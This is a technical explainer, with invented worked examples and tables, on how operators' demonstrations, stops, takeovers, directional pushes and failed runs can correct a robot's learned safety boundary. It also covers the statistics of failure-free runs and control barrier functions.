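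The classifier also uses only the robot's sensor readings. If the operator judged the step safe because of something the sensors didn't record, the new label may lead the classifier to label dangerous steps with the same readings safe too.

### Finding a false alarm worth correcting

Most false alarms do no harm, because they cover places the robot has no reason to go. To find the ones that matter, the software can log the location, the sensor readings and the rejected action whenever the safety function overrules the policy. The operator can probably ignore a single refusal in a corner, but one that recurs on the way to a goal deserves attention.

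The operator also needs to see where the boundary lies. Mehak, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration* that non-experts who teach a robot by demonstration struggle to tell what it has learned. Such a demonstrator may repeat runs the robot doesn't need and leave the gaps unfilled. Mehak and colleagues mention earlier methods that show teachers what a robot has and hasn't yet learned, but note that those studies did not address the effect on demonstrators' performance.

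A proposed experiment would test whether people give a robot better demonstrations after extra instruction on how it learns from them. Participants would guide a robot arm by hand to place an object in one task and slide it onto a chute in another, and one group would get the extra instruction. The researchers would compare the quality of the demonstrations and measure the participants' workload with a questionnaire, motion capture and pupil size. It seems likely that operators would correct a safety boundary better if they could see it, but the paper can't confirm this because it is a plan without results and deals with teaching tasks rather than safety boundaries.

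A simple display for a rescue robot could colour the terrain map, with one colour for places that the simulator accepted, another for places that only the classifier accepted, and a third for refusals. The operator could then tell the core from the extension, which they might want to treat with more suspicion.

The display would be more useful if it gave the reason for each refusal. For example, if the cautious simulator tested several levels of grip, the display could show which ones led to the refusal. If the simulated robot topples on this step only when the grip is poor, an operator who can see dry, rough wood has a specific reason to doubt the refusal. But if it topples at every level of grip, the dry wood is no reason to try the step.

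### Three climbs

In the invented example, the robot's simulator accepts steps up to 10 cm. The true limit is 18 cm, but nobody on the site knows this. The operator takes the robot up steps of 12, 14 and 16 cm without trouble.

The software also needs unsafe examples. It can get fairly trustworthy ones by running the simulator with favourable values instead of cautious ones. A step that the simulated robot can't climb even with excellent grip is probably too high. If it fails at 24 cm and above, heights between 10 and 24 cm are undecided, and the operator's climbs are in that range.

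The software can put the new boundary at the highest successful climb or halfway between that climb and the lowest unsafe example. When height is the only measurement, a support vector machine that separates safe and unsafe examples with the widest possible margin puts the boundary at the halfway point.

| Highest safe example | Boundary at that height: safe range still refused | Halfway boundary | Halfway boundary: unsafe range accepted |
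|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm (simulator) | 8 cm | 17 cm | none |
| 12 cm | 6 cm | 18 cm | none |
| 14 cm | 4 cm | 19 cm | 1 cm |
| 16 cm | 2 cm | 20 cm | 2 cm |

Stopping the boundary at the highest successful climb removes three quarters of the false alarms and adds no missed hazards. The halfway rule removes all the false alarms, but after the third climb it lets the robot attempt 19 cm steps, which it can't climb. Each successful climb raises the boundary, and the last two raise it above the true limit.

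The check on α wouldn't detect this. All the unsafe examples are at 24 cm or higher, so the boundary at 20 cm excludes them all and the measured share of missed hazards is zero. The true share is 2 cm out of the 12 cm between 18 and 30 cm, or about 17%, more than three times a limit of 5%. A low measured rate is weak evidence of a low true rate unless some of the unsafe examples lie close to the new boundary, and those are the hardest to collect without breaking something.

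So it is safer for a designer to extend the boundary only as far as the operator has demonstrated until there is evidence from beyond that point. Even this rule assumes that a lower step is never harder than a higher one. That assumption is reasonable for step height if everything else stays the same, but not for flipper angle, where the robot may cope with two settings and fail at one in between.

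### The pallet experiment, with the simulator alone

The Prague group's 2016 experiment did not use such corrections. Pecka and colleagues argued that it is hard to guarantee anything about a model learned from real samples without prior knowledge of the physics. They therefore used the cautious simulator to certify every policy, without manual examples or a classifier to extend it.

Their algorithm searches over a probability distribution *p* of policies. In simplified form, with ω for the parameters of a policy, it solves:

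maximise Σ p(ω) R(ω)

subject to Σ p(ω) (1 − S(ω)) ≤ δ

R is the reward, and S is 1 if the simulated run was safe and 0 if it wasn't. With δ = 0.2, at most 20% of the policies in the distribution may be unsafe. A further constraint keeps each new distribution close to the last one, so the search stays near policies it has already evaluated.

A made-up problem with a single parameter illustrates the effect. The reward was highest at ω = 0, but only values above 0.5 were safe. When at least 60% of the samples had to be safe, the algorithm produced a distribution in which 60.6% were. It met the requirement almost exactly and used the remaining samples to seek higher rewards. This is why the separate simulator test before each run on the real robot mattered so much.

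The simulated search took 10 to 30 rounds of about 150 runs each. On the real pallet, the average reward dropped to 0.73 in the first ten runs, then recovered and passed the simulated figure in the next ten. The real runs corrected the algorithm's estimate of the reward, but not its estimate of safety. The paper notes that a simulator, unlike a statistical model, is not easy to update with new samples. Any safe policy that the simulator had wrongly rejected would therefore have stayed rejected throughout the real runs.

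That did little harm on the pallet. The researchers also compared the new policy with an earlier controller trained on a large set of manually annotated data. Over ten runs each, the two had essentially the same distribution of pitch angles, and the new policy's accelerations were no more dangerous. For this obstacle, a careful simulator replaced a lot of human labelling. But the experiment had only one kind of obstacle, so it can't show how often the same simulator would classify as unsafe something the robot could climb.

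A corrected safety function could take the simulator's place in this algorithm, because the search uses only a 0 or a 1 for each policy. The software could simulate a run and set S to 1 if every state and action in the run fell inside the corrected boundary. Pecka and colleagues left other classes of safety function to future work.

### What runs without a failure prove

The researchers report that the learning process was safe over the two rounds on the real pallet, which totaled 20 runs. How low a failure rate can we infer from 20 runs?

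If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
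| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A robot that fails on one run in eight could complete 20 runs unharmed. As a rough guide, when no failures have been observed, the highest failure rate compatible with the results is 3 divided by the number of runs. By this measure, the operator's three climbs in the example prove almost nothing. Their value comes from the assumption that climbing is physically regular, so a robot that managed 16 cm comfortably once will usually manage it again.

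Even the 14% doesn't strictly apply to the pallet experiment, because the formula requires independent runs under identical conditions, and the algorithm changed the policy between the first ten runs and the second. If the result depends mostly on the pallet, five runs on each of four pallets provide evidence closer to that of four runs than of 20. For four runs, the highest compatible rate is 53%.

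The formula is even less reliable when the operator hand-picks the runs. Suppose a robot fails on 0.1% of dry steps and 30% of wet ones, and half the steps it will meet are wet, so its overall failure rate is about 15%. An operator who waits for dry weather has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and the table would then give a failure rate below 1%. More dry runs would make that result look more certain but no more accurate.

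Operators also stop runs that are going badly. This protects the robot, but a count that leaves those runs out will show few failures even if the true rate is high. One remedy is to count each of these rescues as a failure. A single rescue in 20 runs raises the highest failure rate compatible with the results from 14% to about 22%.

It therefore makes sense to keep two sets of runs. In the first, the operator chooses freely and looks for false alarms. In the second, someone draws the steps, surfaces and starting positions at random from the conditions the robot will face, and the robot drives under its own policy. Only the second set can be used to estimate a failure rate. After each retraining, the region that the robot newly calls safe needs its own tests, because 300 good runs on steps below 10 cm don't show whether the robot can handle steps of 15 cm.

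Even a well-designed test of this kind estimates the fraction of accepted states that are unsafe. This differs from α, which limits the fraction of unsafe states that the function accepts. Suppose a function accepts 5% of unsafe states and 60% of safe ones. In a yard where one state in ten is unsafe, 0.9% of the states it accepts are unsafe. In a collapsed building where half the states are unsafe, the figure is 7.7%. The function and its α are the same in both places, but each state the robot enters is about eight times as likely to be unsafe in the building.

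### Expanding the boundary automatically

Some algorithms expand a safe region without needing an operator to judge every step. The best known is SafeOpt, which tunes the settings of a controller. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) describes SafeOpt and extends it. SafeOpt starts with at least one setting already known to be safe, which can be very conservative, such as a policy that barely moves a mobile robot.

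Each trial returns a noisy measurement of the reward and of a safety margin, such as the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle during the run. A margin below zero means failure. The algorithm fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the margin at untried settings and also how uncertain each prediction is. From this it calculates a lower bound, *l*, which the true margin exceeds with high probability. It then accepts a new setting *a* if some setting *a′* that it already considers safe satisfies

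l(a′) − L × ‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

L is the most that the margin can change when the setting changes by one unit. The rule allows a new setting only if the margin at the old one is at least as large as the most the margin could shrink between the two.

The same arithmetic can guide an operator. Suppose the invented robot has 12 degrees of tilt to spare on a 10 cm step and loses 1.5 degrees with every extra centimetre, so that nothing is left at 18 cm. The designer doesn't know this and cautiously assumes a loss of up to 3 degrees per centimetre. Ignoring measurement noise, the rule gives:

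| Step just climbed | Tilt to spare | Highest step allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 12° | 14 cm |
| 14 cm | 6° | 16 cm |
| 16 cm | 3° | 17 cm |
| 17 cm | 1.5° | 17.5 cm |

The increments shrink as the margin does, and the robot approaches 18 cm without passing it. But if the designer had assumed a loss of only 1 degree per centimetre, the rule would have allowed 22 cm straight after the first climb, and the robot would have toppled. The guarantee therefore depends on L being large enough, which an operator's recordings can disprove but not prove, since the margin may fall faster at a height nobody has tried.

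Related methods apply the idea to other kinds of boundary. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents a method for exploring under an unknown safety constraint that depends on states and actions, which is closer to the step example than a constraint on controller settings. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) uses a Gaussian process to classify regions as safe or unsafe, derives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and tests the method on keeping an inverted pendulum upright.

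### Safe regions on the far side of a hazard

SafeOpt expands from settings already known to be safe, so it can't cross a band of unsafe settings. Suppose a tracked robot can climb a step with its flippers nearly flat or steeply raised, but the flippers catch on the edge at angles in between. If SafeOpt starts with flat flippers, the safety margin shrinks to nothing as the angle approaches the unsafe band, so the algorithm will never try the steep angles, even if they work much better. Sukhija and colleagues found safe regions separated in this way when tuning a robot arm's controller.

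GoSafeOpt gets across by taking a controlled risk. It alternates between two stages:

1. In local exploration, it expands the safe region much as SafeOpt does. It also stores the states that the system passes through, together with the setting that was in use. Each of these settings can later serve as a backup policy from states near the stored one.
2. In global exploration, it tries a setting outside the known safe region and monitors the state throughout the run. When necessary, it switches to one of the stored backup policies. If a new setting turns out to be safe, the algorithm returns to local exploration and expands the new region. If it finds no new region, it stops and recommends the best setting so far.

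GoSafeOpt must switch to a backup policy while that policy can still keep the system safe. It therefore relies on regular measurements of the state and a known limit on how far the system can move between measurements. Safety must also depend on the worst single moment of a run, such as the smallest distance from an obstacle. If damage builds up over time, as wear does, the total for a run can exceed the safety limit even though the parts before and after the switch were each safe.

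Under these and a few other assumptions, the researchers prove that exploration is safe with high probability and that the algorithm finds the best safe setting. They tested it in simulation and on a real seven-joint arm, where it performed considerably better than SafeOpt. An earlier version, GoSafe, could also cross unsafe bands, but it had to divide the possible states into a coarse grid, which becomes difficult with more than three dimensions.

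An operator can get across the band more directly by demonstrating that a steep flipper angle is safe. SafeOpt's starting set can have more than one part, so the algorithm can then expand from the flat and steep angles at the same time. The demonstration has to use a fixed setting, however. An operator who adjusts the flippers throughout the climb shows that the step is passable, but the run doesn't correspond to any single setting that SafeOpt could start from. It would be better to fix the angle and let the controller drive, with the operator ready to stop it. The operator then does the job of GoSafeOpt's backup policies and can recognise a problem that no earlier run contained, but is limited by human reaction time.

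GoSafeOpt starts every run from the same known state, so it can't learn about areas that a physical barrier stops the robot from reaching, such as a floor at the top of a staircase. An operator can carry the robot up the stairs and record a demonstration there.

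## How does an operator reveal dangerous regions that the robot calls safe?

A successful run can show that a state the safety function labels unsafe is actually safe, but it can't reveal a dangerous state labeled safe. A lucky run through the dangerous state would seem to confirm the label, and a successful run elsewhere wouldn't test it.

In the invented step-climbing example, three good climbs raised the halfway boundary to 20 cm, although the robot's true limit is 18 cm. Further climbs of up to 16 cm would not move the boundary, however many the robot made. Suppose the robot then tries a 19 cm step and the operator stops it because its nose rises too far. If the software records 19 cm as unsafe, the halfway boundary drops to 17.5 cm. This removes all the missed hazards but creates false alarms for steps between 17.5 and 18 cm.

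The stop worked because the operator saw the danger before the robot tipped over. An operator can also warn the software by taking over the controls or pushing the robot in a safer direction. If no warning comes in time, the software can still learn from the failed run. For each of these signals, the software needs a rule for which states to mark as unsafe and how far to extend the mark to similar states.

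### Stopping a run that looks unsafe

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, by Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), the operator only has to watch the robot's runs, which can be simulated, and end any run that starts to look unsafe. The last state of each stopped run becomes an *error state*, and a new state counts as suspect if it lies within a distance *r* of any error state. This reverses García and Fernández's distance rule, which counts states near the safe recordings as safe.

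The remaining problem is to choose *r*. If it is too small, many hazards will fall outside the suspect region, and if it is too large, the robot will hardly be able to move. Feldman and colleagues choose *r* by *conformal prediction*, the ranking argument that the previous section applied to 19 unsafe examples.

Suppose the operator has stopped *N* runs. Give each error state a score, which is its distance to the nearest other error state. If the next error state comes from the same source, the chance that its score is no larger than the *k*-th smallest of the old scores is *k*/(*N* + 1). To catch at least a share 1 − ε of future error states, *k* must be at least (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), and the smallest whole number that satisfies this is

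k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". The radius *r* is the *k*-th smallest score.

With 25 stops and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, so *k* is 24. The radius is the second-largest of the 25 distances, and the region contains at least 24/26, or 92%, of future error states on average. Twenty-five stops are too few to guarantee an average miss rate below 1/26, or 3.8%, because *k* would have to exceed 25. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% would take at least 99 stops.

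For a fair ranking, the software should include the new state when it measures the old states' distances to their nearest neighbours, but it has to fix *r* before the new state arrives. Feldman and colleagues prove that leaving the new state out does no harm. An extra point can only shorten those distances, so omitting it can only make *r* larger and the region more cautious. The method can therefore use every stop both to draw the region and to calibrate it, whereas Luo and colleagues' method needs separate examples for calibration.

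### A region drawn from nine stops

Here is a made-up case with a single measurement. An operator stops a climbing robot nine times because it is tilting too far:

| Tilt at the stop | 24° | 25° | 27° | 28° | 31° | 33° | 34° | 38° | 44° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest other stop | 1° | 1° | 1° | 1° | 2° | 1° | 1° | 4° | 6° |

With ε = 0.2, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest distance is 4°. The suspect region covers everything within 4° of a stop, from 20° to 48°.

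The region doesn't include 60°, even though 60° is worse than 44°, because the operator always stopped the run before the robot tilted that far. This causes no trouble while the robot tilts gradually, since it has to pass through the suspect range first. But a robot that slips and jumps from 15° to 60° between two measurements would not set off an alarm. The method estimates where runs under the current policy first become unsafe, which is a smaller set than all the unsafe states.

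### What the guarantee covers

Feldman and colleagues prove that, over a complete run, the chance of getting no alert is at most ε if the operator would have stopped the run. This bound limits missed hazards but not false alarms, and as with the 19 examples, it holds only on average.

In the proof, an alert counts as a success even if it arrives at the moment the operator would have stopped the run. If the operator stops runs only at the point of collision, an alert then satisfies the guarantee. Useful warning time has to come from the labels. The operator can stop runs early, or the software can mark a state several steps before the stop.

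If a share β of the robot's runs becomes unsafe, at most ε × β of all runs become unsafe without an alert. For example, if a policy fails in 52% of runs and ε = 0.1, at most 5.2% of all runs fail without an alert.

All of this depends on future error states coming from the same source as the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues tested what happens when the source changes by varying how often a simulated quadcopter started on each side of a room, which changed the obstacles it hit. When a quarter of the training runs had started on one side, the miss rate stayed near the chosen 5% even if the later mix of starts was very different. When no training runs had started on that side, the miss rate rose steeply as later starts there became more common. Having a few examples of each kind of failure seems to matter more than matching how often each kind occurs.

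### Tests on a quadcopter

In one simulation, a quadcopter flew across a room with four obstacles that its planner didn't know about, and it crashed in 52% of the runs. The simulator ended each run at the collision, so no person was needed. Feldman and colleagues built a warning system from 25 crashes with ε = 0.2. In 50 new runs, the system triggered often and the quadcopter never crashed.

To reduce false alarms, the researchers also used the safe runs, subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest error state. A state close to both was then less likely to raise an alarm. At equal miss rates, this caused fewer false alarms than using the error states alone. Using only the safe states did badly because new runs could start far from any recorded safe run. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, did about as well as the new method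 when the researchers gave safe and unsafe examples equal weight, but they had to set aside 10 of the 25 crashes to calibrate it.

In the next test, the quadcopter responded to alerts. Whenever its plan entered the suspect region, it switched to a backup policy that steered it towards a recorded safe flight. With ε = 0.1, collisions fell from 52% to 14% in 50 runs. The 14% rate is well above the 5.2% limit, but that limit applies only to failures without an alert and does not guarantee that the backup succeeds. Over 20 repetitions with fresh data, the collision rate came close to ε × β.

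Forbidding the planner from entering the suspect region worked much less well, with collisions in 32% of runs. The quadcopter curved away from the places where it had crashed before and hit the corners of the obstacles instead. Once the software forbids the old error states, any new ones come from a different source, so the guarantee no longer applies. A missed hazard can therefore reappear just outside the region an operator has marked.

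The tests with human labels were smaller. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights through a gate and stopped the 45 in which the quadcopter seemed likely to miss it. A warning system that used camera images kept the average miss rate below ε. For the hardware test, one researcher watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 because the quadcopter flew too close to a table, through a ladder, or too near or under a gate. A real quadcopter then made 30 flights over six routes using the corrected policy and avoided some of this behaviour. These flights were compared with simulated flights of the old policy, so they show that the correction can carry over to hardware but don't measure how many failures it prevented.

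### Taking over the controls

An operator beside a real robot may have to do more than end the run. *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017) describes an early approach in which a person blocked a learning system's catastrophic actions before they took effect. Blocking an action marks it as dangerous in one state, while taking control of the robot also shows how to get back to safety. Most methods use that recovery to train the robot's policy.

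Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, also use the moment of takeover to set a safety boundary. Their task was to drive a car along a two-lane road and weave between parked cars. The policy consisted of several neural networks, each of which proposed a steering angle and a speed. When the proposals differ a lot, the situation is probably unlike the training data. The researchers call this disagreement *doubt* and calculate it as

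doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the proposed steering angles and speeds.

The operator takes over whenever the car enters a state that looks unsafe, and the software logs the doubt at that moment. After training, it counts a state as safe if its doubt is at most τ, the average of the last quarter of the logged values. It ignores the earlier values because they came from less-trained versions of the policy.

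In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the trained policy from states on either side of this threshold. They drew both groups from the same range of positions, angles and speeds near an obstacle, so they weren't comparing obviously safe states with obviously dangerous ones.

| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt at or below τ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
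| Doubt above τ | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

The threshold clearly separated easier states from harder ones. In 40 random obstacle layouts, it was also close to the best setting for telling free space from occupied space. But the researchers used it only to assess the finished policy. They did not have the car hand over control when doubt rises, which they left to future work.

An average is a strange choice of threshold if the aim is to limit missed hazards. Suppose the last eight takeovers happened at doubts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Their average is 0.45, so the function would classify five of the eight states as safe, although the operator thought each was dangerous enough to take over. Under the ranking argument, the threshold would be 0.2 instead. If the next takeover came from the same source, there would be only a one in nine chance of its doubt falling below 0.2. However,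 the lower threshold would also reject many more safe states.

A single threshold also can't be adjusted for one place alone. When an operator stops a quadcopter beside a ladder, Feldman and colleagues' method marks the states near that ladder, but a takeover in HG-DAgger only moves τ, which applies everywhere. If the networks agree on a bad action, perhaps because a rotten board looks like a sound one, doubt is low at the hazard. A takeover there would lower τ and make the function stricter on every road, but the board might still count as safe.

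### Reading the operator's silence

Operators spend far more time watching the robot than taking over. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, treats the absence of a takeover as a label too. The method assumes that the operator considers some state-action pairs good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves.

The software uses the takeover to split each run into good and bad examples. In the experiments, it marked the last 15 steps before the takeover as bad and everything earlier as good. If the operator takes over after 60 steps, for example, the run yields 45 good examples and 15 bad ones. The researchers chose 15 because the robot planned 15 steps ahead, about 3 metres, so its planner had usually been evaluating the bad state for that many steps before the robot reached it.

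These labels train a cost function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which should be at most zero for good examples and above zero for bad ones. Each example on the wrong side adds a penalty:

good example: max(0, Q(s, a))

bad example: max(0, −Q(s, a))

A good example with a cost of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the total, and one with a cost of −0.4 adds nothing. Training searches for the cost function with the smallest total. Another term favors cost functions that assign lower costs to the operator's actions than to the alternatives, which teaches the robot how to recover. Without that term, the method can learn from an emergency-stop button alone.

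The zero line of *Q* works as a safety boundary, but it generalises differently from the boundaries above. In the driving experiments, *Q* was a weighted sum of a few measurements, including the distance to the nearest obstacle and the sharpness of the turn. A takeover near one wall changes the weight on distance, which moves the boundary near every wall. This spreads the correction quickly, but a hazard that doesn't change any of the chosen measurements has no effect on the cost.

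The researchers tested the method on a real car at one-tenth scale that had to take a sharp right turn:

| | Samples from the operator | All samples | Jerkiness of steering | Average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying complete demonstrations | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Takeovers and silence | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |

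The first two columns give the number of samples the car needed before it consistently avoided collisions, which it never did with copying. The labels from silence made the steering much smoother than with HG-DAgger. They didn't make the car learn faster or keep further from obstacles, although the new method needed fewer samples than HG-DAgger in simulation. This suggests that the car learned mostly about good driving from the silence, and that the takeovers alone were enough for it to learn to avoid the corner.

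How readily the operator steps in also matters. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied when an artificial expert took over. An expert that intervened too soon kept the car from reaching states it could have learned from, and one that rarely intervened gave it too little correction.

Treating silence as approval is risky for a safety boundary because the software will record any hazard the operator overlooks as a good example. Labeling the steps before a takeover as dangerous can also be wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when its progress stalled. A robot that has stopped in front of a shelf may be stuck but safe, so marking its last 15 steps as dangerous would create a false alarm there. Giving the operator separate buttons for "dangerous" and "stuck" would be a simple remedy.

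Modeling when people intervene may also help. *MILE* (2025) presents such a model and tests it with people supervising a real robot. They intervened roughly 30 to 40% of the time, and the model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds did. Software could use a model like this to estimate how strongly an operator's silence in a given state suggests that the state is safe, but the test measured how well the model predicted interventions, not how well it found hazards.

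### Pushing the robot in a safer direction

Sometimes an operator can see that the robot should keep further to the left without wanting to stop it or drive it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use only the direction of such a push. Their robot works by model predictive control, or MPC, which means that it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Each plan must satisfy a safety constraint of the form

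g(plan) = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θᵣφᵣ ≤ 0

The designer chooses the φ terms, which are measurements of the plan, such as its distance from an obstacle. The weights θ determine where the boundary lies, and the robot has to learn them.

At the start, many settings of the weights are possible. The robot picks one and acts on it. If the operator pushes left, the method assumes that left is the safer direction and discards the settings that don't fit. The robot then continues with one of the remaining settings, without restarting. The strength of the push doesn't matter, so pushing too hard doesn't distort the estimate.

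In an invented example with one weight, a robot arm carries a cup along a table and has to keep a minimum distance from the edge. The designer knows only that the right minimum is between 0 and 64 cm, while the operator would accept any minimum from 50 to 60 cm.

| Distance the robot tries | Operator's response | Range still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 32 cm | pushes away from the edge | 32–64 cm |
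| 48 cm | pushes away from the edge | 48–64 cm |
| 56 cm | none | 48–64 cm |

Two pushes are enough, and a third is impossible in this case. Each push halves the range, so a third would leave only 8 cm. But a correct push never removes a distance that the operator would accept, and those distances span 10 cm.

The same reasoning limits the number of corrections when there are several weights. Let V₀ be the volume of all the settings at the start and V_H the volume of those that the operator accepts. If every push removes at least a share *q* of what is left, the number of pushes can't exceed

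ln(V₀ / V_H) / −ln(1 − q)

Suppose there are five weights and the operator accepts a tenth of the range of each, so that V₀ is 100,000 times V_H. A cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region removes at least 37% of it. At that rate, the operator would need at most about 25 pushes. This maximum grows in proportion to the number of weights, although the number of possible settings grows exponentially.

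Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound of this kind for their method. The bound requires the operator's acceptable settings to have some volume, because reaching a single exact point could take endless corrections. If no setting fits all the corrections, the method reports that the chosen form of constraint can't express what the operator wants. A mistaken correction can trigger the same report if it rules out the settings that the operator would have accepted.

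The researchers tried the method with people in two simulated games and on a real robot arm that poured water while moving. They report that the robots learned their constraints from a few tens of corrections. This fits the theory, though an operator who pushes the robot only away from danger doesn't correct false alarms. In the table, the operator might never have pushed a robot that happened to start at 63 cm.

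Xie and colleagues assume that the operator usually gives directional pushes while the robot is still inside the region that the operator considers safe, because a push is useless after a crash. If the robot leaves that region, the operator presses an emergency stop and can restart it from a safe place.

### Finding the dangerous part of a failed run

A beginner steering a powered wheelchair will sometimes hit things. A run with a collision contains evidence of a hazard, but most of the run may have been safe. If the software marks the whole run as unsafe, it will forbid the starting point along with the obstacle.

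Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, find the dangerous part by comparing failed runs with successful ones. The operator only has to say how well each run went as a whole. The software then looks for a smooth function *h* that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In simplified form, it solves:

minimise ‖h‖ + C × (sum of ξ over states in failed runs)

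subject to h ≥ r_safe in every state of a successful run

and h ≤ r_fail + ξ in every state of a failed run

r_safe is positive and r_fail is negative. Each ξ is a *slack*, an amount by which a state from a failed run may exceed its negative label, and the software pays a price *C* for every unit of it. States from successful runs get no slack. When a state appears in both kinds of run, the success therefore wins and the failure's label gives way.

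Suppose one wheelchair run passes through a doorway and turns right, while another passes through the same doorway, turns left and hits a cabinet. With r_safe = 1 and r_fail = −0.5, and leaving aside the effect of neighbouring states, the result is:

| State | Successful run | Failed run | Value of h | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | yes | yes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Doorway | yes | yes | 1 | 1.5 |
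| Floor left of the doorway | no | yes | −0.5 | 0 |
| Beside the cabinet | no | yes | −0.5 | 0 |

The software labels the starting point and the doorway safe, and it correctly labels the place beside the cabinet dangerous. It also labels the floor to the left of the doorway dangerous, though that area may be harmless. If so, someone would have to drive the robot there and back safely to correct the label.

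Prabhakar and Billard tested the method only in simulation, with a point moving around a circular obstacle in two dimensions. All the failed runs ended at the obstacle's edge, yet the learned unsafe region matched the obstacle well. The function also gave a low value to another area, where there were failed runs but not enough successful ones to show it was safe, as with the floor in the table. The wheelchair tests were still at the planning stage.

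In an earlier paper, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2012) used a person's failed attempts to give the robot a starting policy that avoided repeating them, without drawing a safety boundary. They found that the failures contained useful information, but that tasks with more dimensions would probably need extra help from the user. The wheelchair method would probably also need extra help on such tasks, because two runs rarely pass through quite the same state when there are many measurements, so successful runs would show less of each failed run to be safe.

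After a failure, these methods mark different states as dangerous. If a robot starts to slide 30 steps before it falls, Feldman and colleagues' method marks only the last state and Spencer and colleagues' method marks only the last 15 steps, so both miss the start of the slide. Comparing the failed run with successful ones could find the start, provided that no successful run passed through the same states.

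### What each signal costs

| Signal | What the operator has to do | How close the robot comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | watch each run and end the bad ones | no real risk in a simulator; on a real robot, as close as the operator allows |
| Takeover | watch constantly and drive the robot out of trouble | into a state that the operator considers unsafe |
| Directional push | watch and indicate a direction | usually still inside the safe region |
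| Failed run | attempt the task and rate the result | all the way |

Each stop takes only one key press, but the total effort depends on how often the robot fails. A quadcopter that crashes in 52% of its runs produces 25 error states in about 48 runs. A robot that fails once in 100 runs would need about 2,500 runs to produce the same number, and someone would have to watch them all. Stops therefore suit an early policy that still fails often, ideally in a simulator, where failures damage nothing.

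Takeovers require the most skill. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise and react to danger quickly, which rules out many fast machines. Directional pushes require less skill and keep the robot further from harm, but they work only if the designer has already chosen measurements that can describe the hazard. For a slow, expensive robot, it would make sense to collect stops in simulation first, then use pushes on the real machine, with a takeover or an emergency stop in reserve.

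Nobody should deliberately cause failed runs on a real robot, because they are the most dangerous way to collect data. When one happens anyway, the recording is worth keeping because it can reveal a hazard the operator didn't anticipate.

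## Can a boundary learned from demonstrations be proved safe?

A conformal warning system limits how often, on average, the software misses a hazard. Designers would often prefer a stronger guarantee that a robot starting inside the safety boundary will never cross it. Control engineers can prove this with a *control barrier function*, and several groups have tried to learn one from safe demonstrations.

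### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Let *h*(*x*) be a safety function that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The robot's state *x* changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the change that would happen without any control and g(x)u is the effect of the control *u*, such as a braking force. The function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state of the region and a little way beyond it, some available control satisfies

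∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which *h* changes under that control. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, unrelated to the error limit α of the Neyman-Pearson classifier.

At the boundary, both *h* and α(h) are zero, so the control must keep *h* from falling. Inside the region, *h* may fall, but only at a limited rate. With α(h) = h and time in seconds, if *h* starts at 1, it is at least 0.37 after one second, 0.14 after two and 0.05 after three. It can keep shrinking but never reaches zero. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simpler rule that forbids *h* to fall at all can be too restrictive for the robot to do its job.

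The same condition can filter the actions of any policy. At each moment, the software looks for the control closest to the policy's choice among those that satisfy the condition. Because the condition is linear in *u*, a computer can usually solve this problem in real time.

### A robot braking before a drop

Suppose a robot drives towards a drop and can brake at up to 2 m/s². Its state is the distance *d* to the drop and its speed *v*. It needs v²/4 metres to stop, so a sensible safety function is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

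h = d − v²/4

If the robot brakes at *u*, *h* changes at the rate −v(1 − u/2). With α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≥ 2(1 − h/v). At 2 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to the drop | h | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | none, and the robot may still speed up |
| 3 m | 2 m | none |
| 2 m | 1 m | 1 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | 2 m/s², full braking |
| 0.8 m | −0.2 m | 2.2 m/s², impossible |

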